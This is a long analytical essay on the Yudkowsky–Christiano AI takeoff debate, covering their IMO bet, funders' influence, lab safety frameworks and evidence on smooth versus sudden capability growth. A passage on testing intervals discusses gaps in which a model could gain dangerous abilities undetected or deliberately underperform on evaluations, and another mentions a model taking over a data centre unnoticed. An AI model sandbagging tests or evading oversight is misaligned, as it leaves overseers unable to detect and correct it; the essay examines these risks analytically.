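Yudkowsky and Christiano publicly took different sides on only one forecast, which concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard problems for secondary-school students. In November 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test that required a gold medal, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano first said 4%, but raised his estimate to 8% after looking through ten past contests and finding that four solved problems were enough for gold more often than he had remembered.

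Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest reached a gold-medal score in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and most other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge. The developers did not have to publish the AI's code. A bronze or silver medal would not count, because Christiano thought those much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

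He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, but substituted problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

The deadline later caused some confusion. Yudkowsky originally spoke of the ability existing by the end of 2025, but the final terms required it before the 2025 contest. Christiano discussed the difference on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

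In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) noted that no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits. Both models scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve in Yudkowsky's favour, and the question about the deadline no longer mattered.

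Neither model solved problem 6, so the event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. It had nearly happened a year earlier, when one of DeepMind's systems solved problem 6. But problem 3 counted as the hardest that year, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, and the system did not solve problem 3.

### What the win is worth

Yudkowsky was to receive one bit of "epistemic credit" rather than money. This means that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now give him twice as much weight as Christiano, because he gave the outcome a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%. If no AI had won gold, the observer should have given Christiano only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky (92% ÷ 84%).

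Someone who started with a 20% chance that Yudkowsky had the better picture of AI would move to 33%, which doubles the odds. That update may be too large. One reader of the terms proposed multiplying the odds by only 1.05, arguing that neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his advice on reweighting the two men to a footnote. He also noted that the forecast tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was little investment and almost no trend to extrapolate.

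Another reader, who had helped judge a similar contest, cautioned that an AI could win gold in an easy year by combining special-purpose solvers for geometry, equations and inequalities, without much general ability. Such a system might have solved five of the six problems from 2015, for example. The models that won gold in 2025 were instead general-purpose language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so their result is more impressive than the kind of win this reader had warned about.

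Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would raise the second because an early win would suggest that progress depends on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on, rather than on gradual increases in model size. Yudkowsky can fairly count this in his favor. But an AI system had scored one point below gold a year earlier, so the medal itself was not a sudden jump.

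People could also expect a gold medal without sharing Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. One reader took his side of the bet for different reasons and thought most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%. Christiano was uneasy about this and wished Yudkowsky's forecast had been the more unusual one.

### What superforecasters expected

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky wrote that superforecasters had given AI a 1% chance of IMO gold by 2025. A commenter objected that the report on the 2022 tournament gave 2025 as the superforecasters' fifth-percentile date, which implies a chance of at least 5%. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), by the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the superforecasters at 2.3% and the experts on AI at 8.6%. The deadline may explain part of the difference between the 5% and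 2.3% figures, since a percentile of 2025 could cover the whole year and the result came in July.

By these figures, the medal is evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's, because Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability. It is also evidence for Christiano's view over the superforecasters', because he gave it about three and a half times the probability they did. Christiano's 8% was almost the same as the experts' estimate. The superforecasters also underestimated AI on three other tests in the tournament. Across all four, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

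Christiano's low forecast for coding revenue was a common kind of mistake. Todd found that in more recent forecasts, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July.

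A good record on short-term questions may be weak evidence of being right about the larger dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on such questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

### Why they found so few bets

A forecast can separate two views only if their holders assign different probabilities to something people will observe. If Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought there was a 95% chance that world output would grow by less than 10% in 2025, then 3% growth favours neither. As Shah had noticed, they agreed about most of what would happen before the sudden jump in AI capability that Yudkowsky expected, and Yudkowsky expected everyone to die soon after it. Christiano observed that Yudkowsky could not win a bet on growth "until doom".

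Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and somebody spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano didn't expect the first, and expected the second only after people had faced the main danger from AI. He was willing to bet that the world economy would grow fast before any end of the world, and suggested a threshold of about 10% growth for four years. Under his proposal, Yudkowsky would win if output grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before, or if it became clear that there was no time left for a slower acceleration. But Christiano admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, and that the payment would then come just before the end.

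Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make surprising predictions too, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky said that in some scenarios there would be a little value in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end. Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months, but that everything would probably be clear by then without a bet.

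### Errors about dates and errors about takeoff

The Olympiad and revenue forecasts were mostly about timing. Christiano expected both developments, but later or more slowly than they came. Karnofsky made a larger error of the same kind. In 2021 he estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, but by late 2025 he thought the chance was above 50% by about 2031.

Yudkowsky's dates are harder to determine. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and a remark in December 2022 suggested a similar date, but both were partly jokes. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* took them to imply a median of 2028 to 2030, and argued that Cotra's much later forecast would be closer if such an AI arrived after 2037. Yudkowsky replied that his actual answer to Cotra had been that nobody knew.

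The forecasts about investment and Nvidia are more directly relevant to takeoff. The early spending and revenue favour Christiano's prediction of a gradual takeoff, while Nvidia's lasting lead counts against it.

An error about dates can still affect a forecast of takeoff. In September 2021 Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055". Christiano said it would, because an explosion that early would violate some of the prediction's assumptions. He assumed heavy investment, and thought hundreds of billions of dollars would be enough to make it hard for anyone to pull ahead. But the investment also came early, so faster progress alone does not refute his argument.

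## How gradualist assumptions spread among funders and laboratories

In 2008 only a few people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI, most of them at or close to the Singularity Institute, where people expected a sudden takeoff. The field was still small in 2015, when GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the yearly budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford at about $1 million each. By around 2021, some regular users of LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, thought that gradual takeoff had gone from a minority to a majority view there, mainly because of Christiano. By about 2023, the leading AI companies were writing safety plans that relied on takeoff being gradual.

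No survey tracks this change directly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 10% that machines would become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of matching them. Mainstream researchers therefore already doubted a very fast takeoff before Christiano published his essay. In 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 AI safety and governance researchers about several kinds of AI catastrophe, only one of which involved a single system quickly taking over. The researchers disagreed widely about which was most likely. This suggests that specialists no longer took the sudden-takeoff view for granted, but nobody had asked the same questions in 2008.

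### Open Philanthropy's decision of 2016

Funding is an obvious possible explanation for the spread of gradualist assumptions, because one funder came to dominate the field. According to EA Crux Project's *Holden Karnofsky*, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) made $336 million in grants for AI safety, about 60% of the field's external funding.

The organisation made AI risk a priority in 2016. That May, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought expert surveys and past trends offered little guidance, and relied more on long discussions with three young researchers whom he described as close friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He wrote that without this estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but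 a lower priority.

Karnofsky said much less about takeoff speed. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that rapid and unexpected progress would leave society less able to prepare. He thought such progress might happen if a few conceptual breakthroughs had very general uses. He preferred to fund work that would help in many scenarios, and he acknowledged that his advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber". The decision therefore rested on the possibility that transformative AI would come soon, and did not assume that it would come gradually.

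Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, explained how this affected grants in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He said that a major criterion was whether the work would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. He wanted to avoid a world in which transformative AI came early and few people had spent their careers thinking about it. Open Philanthropy therefore funded professors in Berkeley and Montreal and planned fellowships for doctoral students.

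Grants like these may have favoured gradualism without anybody intending it. Machine learning professors usually study existing systems, and their findings are most useful if dangerous systems resemble those. Researchers who expected a sudden break would have had less reason to apply. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave about $14.6 million in general support over four years to MIRI, the main organization arguing for a sudden takeoff. It would probably have given MIRI little if it had been using its money to promote gradualism.

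| Date | Amount | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Doubts about the research, but credit for MIRI's early work and unusual perspective |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive outside review of one result |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years, including a later addition | A committee's combined judgment |
| April 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | The same committee's judgment |

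Before making the first grant, Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers and eight academics review some of MIRI's best recent work. The advisers compared the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It still gave $500,000, partly because MIRI was unusually worried about catastrophic accidents and the field needed some people who looked for ways standard approaches could fail. Christiano, one of the advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

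Open Philanthropy's stated doubts were about the value of MIRI's research and the way MIRI communicated, not its views on takeoff. Short timelines were also a reason to give MIRI less, because the advisers agreed that its theoretical research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

The increase in 2017 followed a review of MIRI's work on *logical induction*, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes the reviewer as an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy had also feared that a large grant would look like too strong an endorsement, but worried less once it had made other grants in the field. After the 2020 grant, MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to provide $4.38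 million a year, roughly 60% of its budget.

Open Philanthropy also funded some of the research on gradual progress, but with much smaller sums. After an initial grant in December 2016, AI Impacts received $100,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2018 and another $50,000 later. Davidson and Cotra handled the $50,000 grant.

### How the ideas reached the laboratories

People changing jobs probably did more than grants to bring gradualism into AI companies. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021, where he led research on aligning language models. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic and later became the independent organisation METR. In April 2024 the United States government made Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Cotra stayed at Open Philanthropy after writing her timelines report and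 later led its grants for technical safety research.

Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and left for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in April 2024, according to *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024). Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as working at Anthropic, which his former adviser Amodei runs. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI a $30 million grant, which Dewey described as an active partnership rather than an ordinary donation.

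Shah, whose research group at Berkeley received money from Open Philanthropy, agrees that many people deferred to its views. In his reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he attributes this more to its staff's reputation as good thinkers than to their control of funding, and compares it to other people's deference to Yudkowsky. Reputation and money are hard to separate, since a large funder can pay its staff to spend a year on one report and can expect the whole field to read it. But funding doesn't explain well why Christiano influenced people who could read the same arguments and judge for themselves. His account also became easier to believe as language models visibly improved with each larger version.

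### Gradual release

In February 2023, Altman set out OpenAI's strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued for releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people and institutions could adapt and the company could learn from its mistakes. He thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff.

One of his reasons was the *compute overhang*, the stock of chips that becomes available to an AI once someone works out how to build it. If AGI arrives early, the world will have fewer chips on which to run or improve it, so takeoff should be slower. But this depends on how many chips companies buy in the meantime. Successful products attract investment in data centres, and the spending that followed ChatGPT greatly increased the stock of chips. Releasing AI early can therefore increase the overhang that the strategy was supposed to limit.

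Gradual release can also fail to give warning of a jump. Suppose a company releases a slightly better model every three months, and then a new training method produces one that is far more capable than the last. The company can still delay the new model's release or offer it to a few customers first. But its experience with the earlier models may not apply, and the danger may begin before any release, when its own staff start using the model. Altman expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly, and thought that companies might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

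### Testing at intervals

The first safety frameworks relied on a more precise assumption about continuity. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests for dangerous abilities each time a model's *effective compute* (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and every three months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold increase or major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further refinement.

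These intervals can be long. In a 100-day training run that uses computation at a steady rate, a company testing at fourfold intervals could test the model on day 25, after a quarter of the computation, and not again until day 100. A twofold interval would leave a gap of 50 days, and a sixfold interval a gap of 83.

Anthropic tried to allow for this with a safety buffer. It aimed to set its warning thresholds low enough that a model which had just passed a test would need more than another sixfold increase in computation to become dangerous. Tests were due after every fourfold increase, so the next one should come before the model reached that point. This works if abilities grow fairly predictably with computation. If a model went from harmless to dangerous within one fourfold increase, testing would detect the dangerous ability only after the model had it. That might be soon enough if the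 model couldn't act outside its training environment, but not if staff were already using it or if it could deliberately do badly on the test. OpenAI's rule about algorithmic breakthroughs partly covers such jumps, but only if researchers recognise a breakthrough when they make one.

A test also helps only if the company acts on the result. The newsletter *AI #163* reports that in 2026 the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that following such a rule blindly while competitors continued would not make the world safer. Karnofsky supported the change and thought making specific commitments had been a mistake. Anthropic's reasoning fits a distributed takeoff, because one company's pause would matter much more if that company were far ahead.

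### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford of letting bad estimates control the field's funding. He said their median estimate for AGI was 30 or more years away and that they put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% or less. His main examples were Cotra's timelines report and Joe Carlsmith's report, which put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that these views would determine MIRI's chances of funding. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had held real power over grants before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views.

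Shah agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10% risk fairly summarised Open Philanthropy's views around 2020. But he thought these numbers made little difference to technical grants, because funders usually concentrate on cases where AI comes soon and the risk is high, which they find easier to influence. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, similarly believed that most of Open Philanthropy's safety funding was aimed at cases with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, and that a funder who ignored those cases would have made very different grants.

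Karnofsky wrote that from 2016 to 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He had thought a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 was reason enough to act urgently. He also thought that doing what people with the shortest timelines wanted would often have been worse, since many of them favoured less work on policy and much looser spending on alignment.

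Documents from the time support these replies on timelines. Karnofsky, in a 2016 post, and Dewey, in a 2017 talk, both said that the possibility of AGI within 20 years guided the programme. These statements are better evidence than recollections from 2025, because neither man was answering Yudkowsky's accusation. The replies are less well supported on risk, because Shlegeris believed that higher risk estimates had influenced grants in the same way but said he had not presented evidence for this.

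Both reports also appeared too late to determine any of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI. Open Philanthropy announced the largest in April 2020, five months before Cotra shared her draft and a year before Carlsmith's report. The reports could have affected MIRI's chances of later funding, and Cotra's and Carlsmith's colleagues may have held similar views before the reports appeared.

Toby Ord's figures count against the charge about Oxford. In the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he reports the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people's median dates for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those dates was 2034, only 17 years after the exercise.

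### Hidden views and public ones

Yudkowsky replied that a funder's stated views still shape the work it gets. If its staff tell researchers that AI is probably decades away and unlikely to kill everyone, he argued, they will attract people who agree and teach others what to write. He thought many of the resulting papers did more harm than good. He accepted that the staff were earnest but thought they underestimated how hard it was to keep their beliefs independent of what their funders and friends wanted to hear.

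Shah remembered Open Philanthropy staff trying to prevent this. While he was at Berkeley, he asked one of them for an opinion and was frustrated when they declined to give one so that grantees would not adapt to it. The policy might have reduced conformity to private opinions, but researchers could still read the published reports.

Secrecy may also have made funders' timelines look longer to the public than they were. Another participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so publicly, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. The philosopher William MacAskill also had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. If these accounts are right,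 Yudkowsky was wrong about much of what the funders believed, though he was closer to right about what outsiders heard from them.

There were public exceptions. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was rejecting both the low estimates that Yudkowsky complained about and estimates as high as Yudkowsky's own.

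### What the thread leaves out

Hardly any of this was about takeoff speed. The main exception is Davidson's model of how AI might speed up its own development, which Open Philanthropy published about two months after ChatGPT's release. An engineer who worked on it wrote that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT came out. So Open Philanthropy was paying for research on a fast takeoff while Yudkowsky and Christiano were still arguing about one. But Yudkowsky had asked about control over grants, which a research project does not provide.

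Preparing for early AGI is also different from preparing for a sudden takeoff. Training more safety researchers, for example, helps if AGI comes within 20 years, whether progress is smooth or abrupt. To show that gradualism controlled the funding, somebody would have to find promising projects that Open Philanthropy turned down because they would pay off only in a sudden takeoff, and nobody in the discussion named such a project.

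## Whether AI capabilities have grown smoothly since 2020

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff assumed that each new AI system would be only somewhat better than the last. Researchers have since tracked several measures relevant to this assumption, and their trends have different shapes.

### Scaling laws

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts, so better predictions lower the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss equal to the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

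In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power of the computation used for training. Their exponent was about 0.05, so ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11%, and a million times as much halves it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A company could therefore use small models to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it, which is the sort of regularity gradualists expected.

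A scaling law predicts the performance of models built in one way, and models built in a better way can exceed that prediction. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and took about the same computation to train, but it performed better.

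### Abilities that appear suddenly

Models' abilities did not always improve as smoothly as their loss. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had, and called them *emergent*. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

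In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training method might be the cause. PaLM, a later Google model with the same basic design, was trained with about eight times as much computation and passed. Even GPT-3's developers could not tell whether it needed a new design or training method, or just more training.

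Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method creates the jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that continuous measures give "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance". Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. Steady improvement at each step can then take the model's score from poor to excellent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%.

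Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, as small models grew, they assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. But this did not let anyone predict how large a model had to be before its score would rise. Wei and colleagues also noted sudden improvement on multiple-choice tests, which have no chain of steps to score.

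Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the reply directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of text and gave them 12 tests. On eight, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss dropped below about 2.2. For two of these four, they also measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, which is not an all-or-nothing score, and still found a threshold.

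So the way tasks are scored explains some of the sudden improvements but not all. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found are also less dramatic than the word "emergent" suggests, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. A forecaster would have missed the start of a gradual climb rather than a sudden jump to high scores.

### Tasks with no partial credit

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a sudden change from failing to passing can matter, because many real tasks give no partial credit. A proof with one false step is invalid, and an intruder who gets past four of a network's five defences has still failed. Such tasks are like a bridge, which is useless if it stops just short of the far bank. Christiano thought few technologies were like this.

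| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The table assumes that one mistake ruins the whole task, so a model that can notice and correct its mistakes will succeed more often than the table shows. Improving the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference to ten-step tasks, but it raises success on hundred-step tasks from 37% to 90%.

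These figures also show why an average can be smooth when its parts are not. The economy contains tasks of every length, and a steadily improving model masters them a few at a time, so its total usefulness grows gradually. Gradualists can fairly rely on this in arguments about revenue or output, but it is less reassuring if the danger lies in one long task, such as taking over a data centre without anyone noticing. To predict when a model could do that, we would need to know how many steps the task takes and how reliable the model is at each one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar complaint from Yudkowsky in November 2026, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

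### Time horizons

METR measures progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI has a 50% chance of completing it. If a model were equally likely to make an error at every point in a task, halving its error rate would double its horizon. The horizon would then grow exponentially if the error rate fell by the same percentage each year.

METR first estimated in March 2025 that horizons had been doubling about every seven months and had reached about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and tenfold at the second. At the first rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026.

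The doubling time shortened over several years. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110 days. Greenblatt had thought that much larger reinforcement-learning runs might produce horizons of eight hours by August 2025. Companies ran them, but he saw no very large jump. The post *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

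Individual models sometimes departed from the trend. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. A model released only two and a half months after that one reached about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low. But METR's range for the newer model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The November figure of 27 hours, which comes from new and harder tasks, is close to her original forecast.

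The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

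Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not be equally hard at every length, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models were in the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years may have been less impressive than it looked, but growth since 2025 has been above that range.

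Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI reported and 41 times what Google reported. This comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job. Naam also found a difference in the trend, with OpenAI's internal figure growing much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026.

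### Benchmarks that fill up within months

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the same standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

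FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, took a little longer. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

A steady gain in ability can produce this pattern. Test designers often use a formula in which a model of ability *a* solves a problem of difficulty *d* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)). If all the problems are equally difficult and ability rises at a constant rate, a score that goes from 1% to 79% in eight months will be 1%, 4%, 16%, 46% and 79% at two-month intervals. Most of the rise comes in the last four months, even though ability grew no faster then. Designers also choose problems that current models fail, so scores usually start near zero, where they rise slowly.

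The formula does not prove that ability rose at a constant rate on ARC-AGI-3, because a sudden gain could produce the same first and last scores. To distinguish steady growth from a sudden gain, researchers need a scale that stays useful after models score near the maximum on individual tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to provide one by combining many benchmarks and adjusting for their difficulty.

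Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the following months. Progress had sped up on the first three measures. Two straight lines described them best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

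WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. On the other three measures, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The data therefore don't show whether progress had shifted to a faster constant rate or was still accelerating, the same problem as with Bostrom's growth curves.

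The combined record also hides differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the 2024 speedup in the ECI came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If so, each company's progress sped up once, fairly sharply, and the record of the industry's best models looks smoother than either company's. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI helping with research, whereas nostalgebraist suspects that it may be a delayed version of the 2024 change.

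### How large the jumps were

On all but one measure, recent gains in AI fall well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for a moderate jump.

| Gain | Earlier trend | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of 5 to 12 hours, early 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | About 6 months |
| Exploiting software flaws, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate | About 7 months |
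| ECI record of 169 to 174, November 2026 | 14 points a year | At most 4 months |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, February to November 2026 | Falling 0.022 a year | About 4½ years |

The first figure is very uncertain, since METR's range for Mythos runs from slightly behind the trend to two years ahead. The second comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), which found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear gain in finding them.

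The last figure comes from data that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published in November 2026. The data show the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

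The largest break is, surprisingly, in loss, which was supposed to be the smooth measure. Much of the break comes from how slow the earlier trend was. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss, and OpenAI acknowledges that the code sample is small.

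Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so better prediction need not raise the indexes at the same pace.

The lack of ten-year jumps isn't reassuring when AI is improving this fast. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a ten-year jump from 27 hours would mean an AI could complete tasks that take a person about 30 million years. It is more useful to compare jumps with the time people have to respond. Seven months is more than twice the three-month testing interval in the early safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

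### Whether computation was the cause

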